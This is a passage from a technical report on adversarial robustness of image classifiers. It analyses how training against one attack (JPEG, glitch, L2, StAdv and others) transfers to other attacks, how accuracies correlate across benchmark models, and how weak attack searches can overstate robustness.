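In a 2025 experiment by Dai and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks failed almost completely under StAdv, the 2018 warping attack from which Kang and colleagues adapted their elastic attack. In 2019, by contrast, L2 training brought a substantial gain in UAR against elastic attacks. The two results may well be compatible, because UAR adds up accuracy under weak and strong attacks, and heavy L2 training protected the 2019 networks only against weak elastic distortions. A test at a single high strength would miss that protection. The data sets and the details of the warping also differ, so the 2025 result neither confirms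 nor refutes the 2019 gain, but it does agree with the earlier finding that L2 training fails against strong warping.

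## Whether training against JPEG attacks protects against glitch attacks, and the reverse

Adversarial training against JPEG attacks makes a network much harder to fool with glitch attacks, at least on small pictures, but training against glitch attacks leaves it almost defenceless against JPEG attacks. Both findings come from Dai and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a separate network against each of twelve attack types and tested every network against all twelve. Kang and colleagues used the same design in 2019, before the glitch attack existed. The 2025 experiment seems to be the only published one in which separate networks were trained against JPEG and glitch attacks and each was tested on the other, so both findings depend on one group's training recipe.

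### Twelve networks, twelve attacks

Eight of the twelve attacks are the core set of the 2023 benchmark, including JPEG and glitch, run at the benchmark's medium strength. The other four are L2, L∞, the warping attack StAdv, and ReColor, which shifts a picture's colours. Dai and colleagues ran the whole grid on CIFAR-10 with a wide 28-layer network, and again on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an 18-layer network. Random guessing would score 10% on either dataset. Each network trained for 100 passes through its training pictures, with ten search steps per attack, and was scored after the pass where it did best against its own training attack. The paper is mainly about a penalty added to training, but the figures below come from networks trained without it.

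Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%):

| Trained against | Untouched images | JPEG | Glitch | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 90.3 | 73.5 | 78.4 | 56.5 |
| Glitch | 93.3 | 3.1 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 91.1 | 64.2 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| L∞ | 85.5 | 54.0 | 75.9 | 59.4 |
| Elastic | 94.1 | 11.2 | 50.2 | 1.3 |
| Kaleidoscope | 96.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Accuracy on Imagenette (%):

| Trained against | Untouched images | JPEG | Glitch | L2 |
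|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 88.4 | 80.9 | 44.8 | 85.6 |
| Glitch | 88.5 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 36.4 |
| L2 | 90.0 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 84.0 |
| L∞ | 84.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 81.7 |
| Elastic | 89.7 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 77.5 |
| Kaleidoscope | 88.1 | 2.2 | 21.1 | 73.5 |

### The missing undefended network

Dai and colleagues did not test a network without adversarial training, which makes their glitch results hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the L2-trained network scored 80.3% under glitch but only 70.0% under L2, the attack it trained on. This is probably because medium-strength glitch is a fairly weak attack on these images, not because L2 training protects better against glitch than against L2. Part of the 80.3% may therefore not come from transferred robustness.

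The L2 column for Imagenette is an extreme case, with attacks so weak that nearly any network can withstand them. Even the kaleidoscope-trained network scores 73.5% there, although it scores 0.0% against L∞ attacks at 8/255. The L2 limit is 1 when colour values run from 0 to 1. This equals 255 on the scale used earlier, which is between the two smallest L2 sizes in the 2019 calibration. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, it changes each colour value by about two thirds of the smallest step an image file can store.

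The missing row matters much less for JPEG, because undefended networks scored close to zero against it in the 2019 follow-up. However, the ordinary ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues tested there had a UAR of 24.9 against the elastic attack, so we can't assume a near-zero baseline for other non-Lp attacks.

The kaleidoscope-trained network is the best available stand-in for an undefended one. On CIFAR-10, it has the highest accuracy of the twelve on unaltered images and scores 0.0% against L2, L∞ and JPEG, as expected of an ordinary network. It scores 33.7% under glitch, but an undefended network might score a few points higher or lower, because kaleidoscope training could have changed the response to glitch. Two other networks with almost no robustness to L2 or L∞ on CIFAR-10 give a sense of the uncertainty, with the wood-trained one scoring 28.0% under glitch and the snow-trained one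 48.0%.

### From JPEG to glitch

With a baseline in hand, transfer can be expressed as the share of the possible gain that a network achieves:

share = (A − B) / (D − B)

where A is the network's accuracy under the attack, B the baseline accuracy, and D the accuracy of a network trained directly against that attack. For the JPEG-trained network under glitch on CIFAR-10, this is (78.4 − 33.7) / (90.8 − 33.7), or 78%. Using the wood-trained network as the baseline gives 80%, and using the snow-trained one gives 71%. So JPEG training provides roughly three quarters of the protection that glitch training itself would.

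On Imagenette, the same calculation gives 37% with the kaleidoscope-trained network as the baseline and 43% with the wood-trained one. JPEG training still helps, but the JPEG-trained network misclassifies more than half of the glitch images. The two experiments differ in picture size, network and data, so the cause of the weaker transfer is unclear. The Imagenette result is probably more relevant to defending systems that handle full-size photographs.

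JPEG training doesn't seem to give any special protection against glitch attacks. L2 training does as well on both data sets, with 80.3% against JPEG training's 78.4% on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% against 44.8% on Imagenette. L∞ training does about as well on CIFAR-10 and much better on Imagenette, at 63.6%. All three probably help by making a network less sensitive to small changes spread across the picture.

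The paper gives a rough idea of how much two rows can differ by chance, because it reports two L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, apparently made by the same recipe. They score 69.7% and 70.0% under L2, but 44.9% and 33.7% under ReColor, which neither was trained on. If accuracy under an unseen attack can vary by 11 points between such similar networks, the differences between JPEG, L2 and L∞ training on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. The 19-point advantage of L∞ over JPEG training on Imagenette is more likely to be real.

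JPEG training helps against glitch attacks, but that doesn't mean it helps against every attack. Under the snow attack on CIFAR-10, the JPEG-trained network scores 21.1%, compared with 24.6% for the L2-trained network and 40.9% for the kaleidoscope-trained network. Training against faint noise may even make a network easier to fool with snowflakes, which cover small regions completely.

### From glitch to JPEG

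Training against glitch attacks gives almost no protection against JPEG attacks. On CIFAR-10, the glitch-trained network scores 3.1% under JPEG, where direct training reaches 73.5%, so it achieves about 4% of the possible gain. On Imagenette, it scores 0.0%, slightly below the kaleidoscope-trained network's 2.2%. The choice of baseline can't change the conclusion, since the raw scores are already close to zero.

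The glitch-trained network classifies 90.8% of glitch images correctly on CIFAR-10, close to its 93.3% on unmodified images, but this robustness transfers little to other attacks. Its average accuracy over all twelve attacks is 20.9%, about the same as the kaleidoscope-trained network's 21.5%, and much of that average comes from glitch itself. The JPEG-trained network averages 42.3%, nearly as much as the L2-trained one.

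Glitch training may make a network more sensitive to faint noise. On Imagenette, the glitch-trained network scores 36.4% under the weak L2 attack, the lowest of the twelve networks. The next lowest, the wood-trained network, scores 50.1%. Both score within a few points of the others on untouched pictures. The CIFAR-10 results can't show such a difference because the L2 attack reduces many of the networks to nearly 0%. Without an undefended network for comparison, it is unclear whether glitch training did harm or the other kinds of training each did a little good.

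### Why the transfer might run one way

One explanation is that the JPEG attacker has far more freedom than the glitch attacker. For a 32-by-32 picture, the JPEG attacker sets 1,536 coefficients separately and can combine them into almost any faint pattern, so a network has to become less sensitive to small changes in general to resist the attack. The glitch attacker can only slide colour channels within horizontal bars. A network can learn to discount that one effect, for instance by relying less on colour at the edges of objects, while staying just as sensitive to faint patterns.

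If this is right, training against the less restricted attack in other pairs should also protect against the more restricted one, but not the reverse. Several CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The table shows each pair in both directions, with the kaleidoscope-trained network as the stand-in baseline.

| Trained against | Tested under | Accuracy (%) | Stand-in baseline (%) | Direct training (%) |
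|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Glitch | 78.4 | 33.7 | 90.8 |
| Glitch | JPEG | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.5 |
| JPEG | Gabor | 68.6 | 39.5 | 92.4 |
| Gabor | JPEG | 2.1 | 0.0 | 73.5 |
| StAdv | Elastic | 76.0 | 2.4 | 79.5 |
| Elastic | StAdv | 7.5 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Pixel | Glitch | 67.5 | 33.7 | 90.8 |
| Glitch | Pixel | 12.5 | 5.8 | 88.4 |
| JPEG | L2 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| L2 | JPEG | 64.2 | 0.0 | 73.5 |

StAdv and elastic attacks are the clearest example of one-way transfer, because both warp the image but StAdv allows finer warps. Training against StAdv protects against elastic attacks nearly as well as elastic training does, but elastic training gives little protection against StAdv. L2 and JPEG attacks both allow almost any faint pattern, and transfer between them is strong in both directions.

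A good score under glitch attacks is poor evidence that a network will withstand JPEG attacks. The network trained against the pixel attack scores 67.5% under glitch but 1.8% under JPEG, and on Imagenette it scores 49.4% and 0.3%. A network can therefore resist glitch fairly well without being robust to faint noise, perhaps because training on coarse blocks also trains it to classify images without clean edges.

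The results on Imagenette are less consistent. The Gabor-trained network keeps 57.7% under JPEG, compared with 2.1% on CIFAR-10, so training against a restricted attack can sometimes transfer widely. Medium-strength elastic attacks are also weak on Imagenette, where the kaleidoscope-trained network keeps 63.0% under them, so the StAdv-trained network's 70.3% shows little transfer. The snow-trained network scores 62.9% under snow, while the other eleven score between 81.5% and 90.6%. Training against snow should improve robustness to it, so this result looks like an experimental fault, either a failed training run or a problem with the snow attack in testing.

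A related experiment gives some support to the faint-noise account. When Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the glitch-trained network's sensitivity to random noise, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under JPEG attack rose from 3.1% to 34.7%, though its accuracy on unattacked images fell by 17 points.

### Learning one attack after another

Developers often learn of a new attack only after a network is in use. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they can instead fine-tune the network, training it briefly on the new attack alone. Dai and colleagues tested how this affects the robustness a network already has. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it for ten passes each on StAdv, L∞ and ReColor. The table gives its accuracy after each stage.

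| Stage | Untouched images (%) | L2 (%) | StAdv (%) | L∞ (%) | ReColor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 training | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Then StAdv alone | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Then L∞ alone | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Then ReColor alone | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

The StAdv round made the network more robust to StAdv but lowered its accuracy by 24 points under L2 and 22 under L∞. The L∞ round then restored accuracy under L2 to 70.5%, even though it used no L2 attacks, but removed most of the new robustness to StAdv. After the third round, which used ReColor, the network classified only 2.5% of pictures correctly under all four attacks, compared with 1.2% before any fine-tuning.

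The networks trained from scratch behave similarly. The L∞-trained one scores 59.4% under L2 but only 6.3% under StAdv, which fits with an L∞ round helping robustness to L2 and harming robustness to StAdv. The StAdv-trained one scores 5.5% under L2 and 0.1% under L∞, so a StAdv round should lower both. But ten passes are too few to erase all the earlier robustness. After the StAdv round, the fine-tuned network still scored 45.5% under L2, about eight times the score of a network trained on StAdv from the start.

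The same sequence on CIFAR-100 caused similar drops in robustness. The StAdv round lowered accuracy under L2 attacks from 41.7% to 18.3%, and the L∞ round lowered accuracy under StAdv attacks from 30.8% to 7.6%. Networks trained on Imagenette lost less robustness. In a sequence that began with L∞, accuracy under StAdv attacks fell only from 71.5% to 65.4% after a ReColor round, and a further L2 round left it unchanged.

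Much of the forgetting happens because fine-tuning leaves out the old attacks. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned a network by attacking each picture with every attack known so far and training on the most harmful result. At the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence, its accuracy was 66.2% under L2, 57.5% under StAdv, 37.8% under L∞ and 69.3% under ReColor, with a union accuracy of 36.0%. Training from scratch on all four attacks by the same rule gave a union accuracy of 37.4%, but took 61 hours compared with about 27 for the whole sequence. They also proposed penalizing how far attacks move a network's outputs, which cut the first drop in L2 accuracy from 24 points to 8 even when they fine-tuned on StAdv alone.

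Training against both attacks doesn't always work, though. In 2019, Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against L∞ and elastic together, again using the more harmful of the two attacked images. At small training sizes (4 for L∞ and 2 for elastic), the network had a UAR of 68 against L∞ and 63 against elastic, only slightly below the 72 and 68 from training against each attack separately. At sizes 8 and 4, it had a UAR of 35 against L∞ and 65 against elastic, while a network trained against elastic alone at size 4 had 36 and 81. Adding the L∞ attack therefore lowered robustness to elastic without improving robustness to L∞.

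None of the attack sequences with published accuracies includes JPEG or glitch. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Imagenette networks on 144 ordered pairs of attacks, including JPEG then glitch and glitch then JPEG, but for these pairs they report only how much their penalty changed the results, not the accuracies before and after. Judging by the cross-table, fine-tuning a JPEG-trained network on glitch alone would probably destroy much of its robustness to JPEG, as the StAdv round did to L2 robustness. The reverse order should do less damage, because JPEG training alone gives some protection against glitch.

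## Correlations across models trained in different ways

In the experiments so far, researchers trained new networks against chosen attacks. They can also run the same attacks on existing networks and check whether those that withstand one attack tend to withstand another. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, so they can test many more architectures and training methods. But existing networks differ in many ways at once, so a correlation between accuracies under two attacks is not enough to identify its cause.

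### Ten models from the 2023 benchmark

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the eight core attacks of their 2023 benchmark, ImageNet-UA, against several ResNet-50s and a wide range of newer networks. These included ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network) and its successor ConvNeXt-V2, vision transformers (ViT, which treat a picture as a sequence of patches), the related Swin design, CLIP (which learned to match pictures with captions), and DINOv2.

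Their main results cover ten models. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent under an L∞ attack at 4/255 and under four of the eight core attacks at medium strength, followed by UA2, the average over all eight.

| Model | L∞ | JPEG | Snow | Glitch | Elastic | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 17.7 | 42.6 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 21.4 | 39.1 | 19.2 |
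| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 17.7 |
| Swin-base | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 31.4 | 15.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 58.0 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 12.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 57.1 | 52.6 | 27.1 | 13.8 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 38.9 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
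| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 34.1 | 39.7 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 |

CutMix is a form of data augmentation that pastes a patch of one training photograph into another. It involves no attack.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that UA2 correlates with Lp robustness among adversarially trained models, but that several models without adversarial training also score well. In the table, for example, ConvNeXt-V2-large beats both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on UA2 despite having an L∞ accuracy of zero. Randomness in the attacks is a small factor, since the standard deviation of UA2 was at most 0.1 points when the benchmark's developers repeated the attacks on two ResNet-50s with five random seeds.

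### Calculating the correlations

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For accuracies x and y under two attacks, with averages x̄ and ȳ over the models,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the models' accuracies lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and around 0 if a line doesn't help to predict one accuracy from the other. The coefficients below are new calculations from the ten published rows and do not come from the benchmark paper.

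| Pair of attacks | All ten models | Without the plain and CutMix ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG and L∞ | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| JPEG and snow | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Glitch and elastic | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| JPEG and glitch | 0.00 | −0.73 |

Across all ten models, the attacks seem to fall into two groups, with JPEG, snow and L∞ in one and glitch and elastic in the other. Removing two models shifts the JPEG–glitch correlation from zero to strongly negative, while the other three correlations barely change. The grouping therefore does not establish that each group exploits its own weakness, or that robustness to JPEG is unrelated to robustness to glitch.

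The correlation coefficient is 0.00 because two opposite tendencies happen to cancel. Average accuracy is 15.27% under JPEG and 13.53% under glitch. The plain ResNet-50 is 15.27 points below the first average and 13.13 below the second, so it adds 15.27 × 13.13, or about 200, to the numerator of the correlation formula. ConvNeXt-V2-huge is also 15.27 points below average under JPEG but 10.27 points above average under glitch, so it contributes about −157. Together, the plain and CutMix ResNet-50s contribute 366.7 and the other eight models contribute −366.5. The total is 0.3, and dividing it by the denominator, about 1,360, gives a coefficient that rounds to 0.00.

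The correlation varies by subset, and r is 0.61 among the four ResNet-50s and −0.79 among the six newer networks. All of these estimates are imprecise because there are so few models. Even if the ten models were a random sample, a coefficient of 0.00 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.63 and 0.63.

### How the choice of models shapes a correlation

The ten models are not a random sample. Kaufmann and colleagues picked some because they lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model beats them on every measure compared, and added several ResNet-50s as baselines. Keeping only frontier models removes those that are mediocre at everything, so the remaining models tend to look as if they trade one strength for another. Adding weak baselines has the opposite effect, because models that fail against every attack raise all the correlations. The coefficient for JPEG and glitch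 therefore depends on how many models of each kind the table includes.

The same problem affects the correlation between UA2 and L∞ robustness. Over all ten models, r is 0.44, and over the four adversarially trained ones it is 0.90, consistent with Kaufmann and colleagues' finding. But the four are two newer networks, which do well on both measures, and two ResNet-50s, which do badly on both. Within each pair, the model with higher L∞ accuracy has the lower UA2. For example, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 scores 4.8 points higher than the L2-trained one under the L∞ attack but 3.9 points lower on UA2. So in this small group, the correlation mostly reflects the gap between old and new architectures.

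A common factor, such as architecture or accuracy on untouched images, affects two accuracies without linking them directly. Suppose every model loses half of its correct answers under a JPEG attack and four fifths under a glitch attack. Models with 50, 60, 70 and 80% accuracy on untouched images would then score 25, 30, 35 and 40% under JPEG and 10, 12, 14 and 16% under glitch. The two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1, although no model has any special defence against either attack.

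Medium-strength JPEG produces a floor effect, meaning the test is so hard that many models score close to zero and the differences between them are hidden. Four of the ten models score 0.0% and a fifth model scores 0.2%. Under glitch, the same five models range from 0.4% to 23.8%, so their JPEG scores can't be used to predict which of them will do better. A weaker JPEG attack might not help much, since the undefended networks in the 2019 experiments failed even at small JPEG sizes.

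*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares many models on ordinary test images and on images from other sources, and often finds that the two accuracies fall along a straight line when plotted against each other. Floor effects also explain why adversarial attacks such as L∞ don't fit this pattern. Ordinarily trained models have little or no robustness to these attacks, while several special training methods give a substantial amount. Two such clusters can produce a high r even if there is no relationship within either one.

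### Where the two groups of attacks come from

The table groups the models by architecture and training, which makes the pattern easier to interpret. It gives each group's average accuracy (%), again calculated for this report from the published rows.

| Group | Models | JPEG | Snow | Glitch | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 2 | 23 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
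| Newer networks, no adversarial training | 4 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 39 |
| Newer networks, adversarial training | 2 | 46 | 29 | 13 | 25 |

Adversarial training is associated with higher accuracy under JPEG and snow attacks in both ResNet-50s and newer networks, so accuracies under those two attacks correlate with each other and with L∞ accuracy. Accuracy under elastic attacks depends mostly on whether the network is newer. Accuracy under glitch attacks depends on both adversarial training and architecture. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s are about 12 points more accurate than other ResNet-50s, but adversarially trained newer networks are about 6 points less accurate than other newer networks.

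The ResNet-50 rows are closer to a controlled experiment, since the architecture stays the same. They suggest that training against L∞ or L2 noise helps against glitch, as it did in the 2025 experiments that trained a separate network for each attack. The newer networks without adversarial training have different architectures, and some are larger or had more pretraining, so their higher glitch scores are weak evidence that adversarial training lowers glitch robustness. Training against one attack could therefore help against the other even when the JPEG–glitch correlation is zero or −0.73.

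In this table, though, more adversarial robustness does not bring more robustness to glitch. The four adversarially trained models range from 6.9% to 52.6% under JPEG, but only from 12.2% to 14.4% under glitch. Adversarial training may give some limited protection against glitch that does not grow with JPEG robustness, but four models are too few to be sure.

### What raises the scores of ordinary models

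Some of Kaufmann and colleagues' smaller comparisons change fewer things at once. For example, they compared ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-V2 networks of similar sizes. ConvNeXt-V2 adds pretraining without labels and a new layer that normalises the network's internal signals.

| Parameters (millions) | UA2, ConvNeXt | UA2, ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 | 10.6 | 19.1 |

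Accuracy on untouched images rises only from 82.1% to 84.3% across the first column and from 83.0% to 85.8% across the second, while UA2 roughly doubles in both, so better general accuracy alone can't explain the gains. JPEG contributes nothing to ConvNeXt-V2-large's average of 19.2 in the ten-model table, so a model can double its average by improving against the other attacks while still having no robustness to JPEG.

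The effect of data augmentation is similarly uneven. CutMix raises the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6 to 6.1. Much of the gain comes from the elastic and wood attacks, where accuracy rises from 4.4% to 17.9% and from 6.3% to 15.5%, respectively. Accuracy under JPEG rises from 0.0% to 0.2%.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared ResNet-50s given Lp adversarial training at three strengths. The strengths happen to match well in accuracy on unperturbed images, which makes the comparison fairer.

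| Training | Accuracy on untouched images (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L2, 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| L2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |

The benchmark's developers recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, in line with the 2019 results. But L2's advantage in the last two rows comes entirely from JPEG, where the L2-trained network scores 39.7% and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The 6.9% is surprisingly low, since the two newer L∞-trained networks score 39.0% and 52.6% on JPEG. Kang and colleagues also found L2 training better against JPEG, so the direction of the gap is believable, but its size depends on one unusual figure.

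### Which attacks go together in larger comparisons

Two larger benchmarks let us check the grouping on other models, though neither includes glitch. The first, MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023), compares 16 defended models on CIFAR-10. Its nine attack types are L1, L2, L∞, two versions of JPEG, elastic, StAdv, ReColor, and a pair of LPIPS-limited attacks counted as one type. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the internal activations of a trained network.

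For each attack type and strength, the benchmark divides a model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained directly against the attack. The best average ratio was 67.76%. The second-best model, at 65.44%, had trained only against L2 attacks of one size, with a million extra synthetic images. Less than 3% of the test attacks counted as already seen, even with weaker L2 attacks included. Training against one attack type can therefore lead to a good average over many others.

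Warping attacks were the hardest to defend against. No model had an average ratio above 38.48% for elastic or 50.35% for StAdv. The overall ranking was a poor guide to which model would best resist warping. The best model against elastic was trained on L∞ attacks and ranked seventh overall, while the best against StAdv was trained on LPIPS attacks and ranked sixth.

Dai and colleagues ran experiments that show which attack types respond in the same way to a change in training, though they did not report correlations between attack types. They trained networks against LPIPS attacks, changed one aspect of the training at a time, and recorded the lowest ratio over the 20 strengths of each attack type. The table gives the general direction of the results.

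| Change | Lp attacks | JPEG | Elastic | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million extra synthetic images | better | better | no gain | worse | worse |
| Larger network | worse | worse | worse | better | better |
| Longer training | better | better | worse | better | better |

Robustness to JPEG changes in the same direction as robustness to the Lp attacks in all three rows, while elastic, StAdv and ReColor each differ from the Lp attacks at least once. This is stronger evidence that JPEG belongs with the Lp attacks than a correlation across unrelated models, because the rest of the training stays the same. It also fits the close mathematical relation between the JPEG attack and Lp noise. The experiments used small images and compared only a few training settings, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of defence.

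Elastic and StAdv both warp the image, but longer training improves robustness to one and reduces robustness to the other. So attacks that look similar to a person may still affect networks differently.

### Correlations over hundreds of models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 706 models. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks at 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks at 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against L∞ attacks at 4/255. The other 15 were trained for robustness to non-Lp attacks or common image corruptions.

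Li and colleagues took 187 of the models from published work, more than half of them from *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defences against Lp attacks. They trained the rest themselves, using 20 convolutional architectures and up to 15 training settings for each.

They tested each model against its training attack and six unseen attacks. Two were Lp attacks, one with the same norm and a larger limit and one with a different norm. The others were ReColor, StAdv and two LPIPS-limited attacks, PPGD and LPA. For each unseen attack, they fitted a straight line to predict a model's accuracy from its accuracy under the training attack. They report R², the share of the variation in accuracy under the unseen attack that the line accounts for. With a single predictor, R² is the square of Pearson's r, so an r of 0.89 gives an R² of about 0.79.

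For the two Lp attacks, R² was above 0.7 in all three groups of models. The correlation was stronger when the attack used the same norm with a larger limit than when it used a different norm. Accuracy under ReColor also correlated well with accuracy under the training attack, but the correlations for PPGD, LPA and StAdv were poor. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞, R² was close to zero for both LPA and StAdv, so a model's L∞ accuracy was almost no help in predicting how well it would withstand them.

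L∞ training may still help against StAdv even if R² within such a group is low, because all 396 models were trained against L∞ attacks and the group has no ordinary networks for comparison. If L∞ training gave every model the same ten points of robustness to StAdv, the correlation could still be zero. Training experiments that include an undefended network can measure that gain, while this correlation shows whether improving L∞ robustness further is likely to help.

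The slope and height of the fitted lines show how much an improvement in L∞ robustness carries over. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under its training attack and estimated that it would average only 52% over the six unseen attacks in the CIFAR-10 L∞ group, 35% in the CIFAR-10 L2 group and 52% in the ImageNet group. These estimates assume that the trends continue far beyond the data, since the best real models scored 71%, 85% and 60% under their training attacks. Still, they suggest that improving the usual Lp defences would leave models highly vulnerable to other attacks.

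Individual models can be far from the line. The CIFAR-10 model with the best L∞ accuracy scored 70.7% under L∞ and averaged 35.8% over the unseen attacks. A model trained with hypersphere embedding, which normalises a network's features and weights, scored 53.8% under L∞ but averaged 46.2% over the unseen attacks. It placed 70th in the published ranking for L∞ robustness but third when the score also counted unseen attacks and new kinds of photographs.

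Li and colleagues also checked how their results depended on the choice of models, which can't be done properly with only the ten models in the table. Some of the networks they had trained were much worse than the published ones, so they removed every model whose accuracy on untouched images and accuracy under the training attack added up to less than 110 percentage points. This left 557 models. They then raised the threshold step by step and recalculated the correlations.

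Among the CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞, removing weaker models lowered R² for ReColor and for the Lp attack with a different norm. The weak models had made these correlations look stronger, as the two ResNet-50s did for JPEG and glitch. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained against L2, removing weaker models raised R² for most unseen attacks. The published models and those trained by Li and colleagues followed two different lines, so mixing them weakened the correlations. A sample of hundreds of models reduces random error, but the correlations still depend on which models it includes.

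Li and colleagues left out the attacks from ImageNet-UA because of limited computing power, so their benchmark provides no large-sample estimate of how JPEG or glitch robustness correlates with L∞ robustness. The correlation for JPEG is likely strong, given the strong results for Lp attacks. The correlation for glitch can't be reliably predicted from either the good result for ReColor or the poor one for StAdv, because glitch both shifts colours and moves parts of the image.

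*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes a comparison of four CLIP models of the same nominal size, ViT-L/14, trained on different collections of images. Their failure rates ranged from 6.3% to 9.5% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, and from 13.2% to 25.8% on images with moderately severe random corruptions. A model trained on carefully selected data from several sources did better on every kind of test, while one trained on data filtered for quality did particularly poorly on geometric masks that cover parts of the image. A very large collection without such quality control brought little benefit. Because the renderings and corruptions are the same for every model, these results concern general robustness more than resistance to an attacker. But they show that training data, too, can raise one kind of robustness without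 raising another.

### Weak searches and illusory robustness

All these correlations assume that the attacks work equally well against every model. If a search fails against one model, that model looks more robust than it is, and the error affects every correlation that includes it. This is a concern for DINOv2 ViT-large, which has the highest UA2 of the ten models but whose L∞ accuracy fell to zero under stronger searches.

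The L∞ accuracies in the ten-model table come from basic projected gradient descent. Kaufmann and colleagues took the stronger searches from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four automatic attacks. The first, APGD-CE, is a gradient search that adjusts its own step size, and the second, APGD-T, pushes the network towards particular wrong labels. The table compares the results with those for the L∞-trained ResNet-50.

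| Model and search | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, basic search (%) | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, APGD-CE (%) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, APGD-CE and APGD-T (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, basic search (%) | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, APGD-CE (%) | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, APGD-CE and APGD-T (%) | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |

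The basic results already suggested that the attack's search was failing on DINOv2. Quadrupling the permitted change, from 2/255 to 8/255, lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.9 for the ResNet-50. A working search would probably have gained more from a much larger budget.

The eight core attacks also use projected gradient descent, so DINOv2's scores against them may be too high as well. Its score of 14.3% under JPEG is especially doubtful, because JPEG is so similar to an Lp attack. If the true score were zero, its UA2 would fall from 27.7 to 25.9, about the same as the adversarially trained ViT-base's 25.8. If its scores under the other attacks were also too high, it would lose first place.

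ConvNeXt-V2's scores of over 20% under glitch are less suspect. The basic search already reduces its accuracy to 0.0% under both L∞ and JPEG, so the network's gradients do lead the attacker to harmful changes. But a search can still work well for one type of attack and badly for another.

Removing DINOv2 barely changes the correlations in the ten-model table. The coefficients are still 0.89 between JPEG and L∞, 0.89 between JPEG and snow, and 0.00 between JPEG and glitch, while the coefficient between glitch and elastic changes from 0.81 to 0.83. The doubt about DINOv2 affects the ranking of the models and DINOv2's own robustness profile much more than the correlations between attacks.

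Large comparisons have the same problem, since testing hundreds of models leaves little computing time for each. Li and colleagues used a fast search called MM5 for Lp attacks and checked it against AutoAttack on the public RobustBench models. The accuracies differed by only 0.16 points on average, but MM5 overestimated the robustness of two models, so the researchers had to use a stronger search for those.

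One of the two used MMA training, which tries to increase the distance between each image and the nearest image that the network gets wrong. MMA was also among the methods that did unusually well against unseen attacks, averaging 10.7 points above the fitted line. The check against AutoAttack did not cover the non-Lp attacks, so part of this advantage could come from attack searches that work badly on MMA-trained models.

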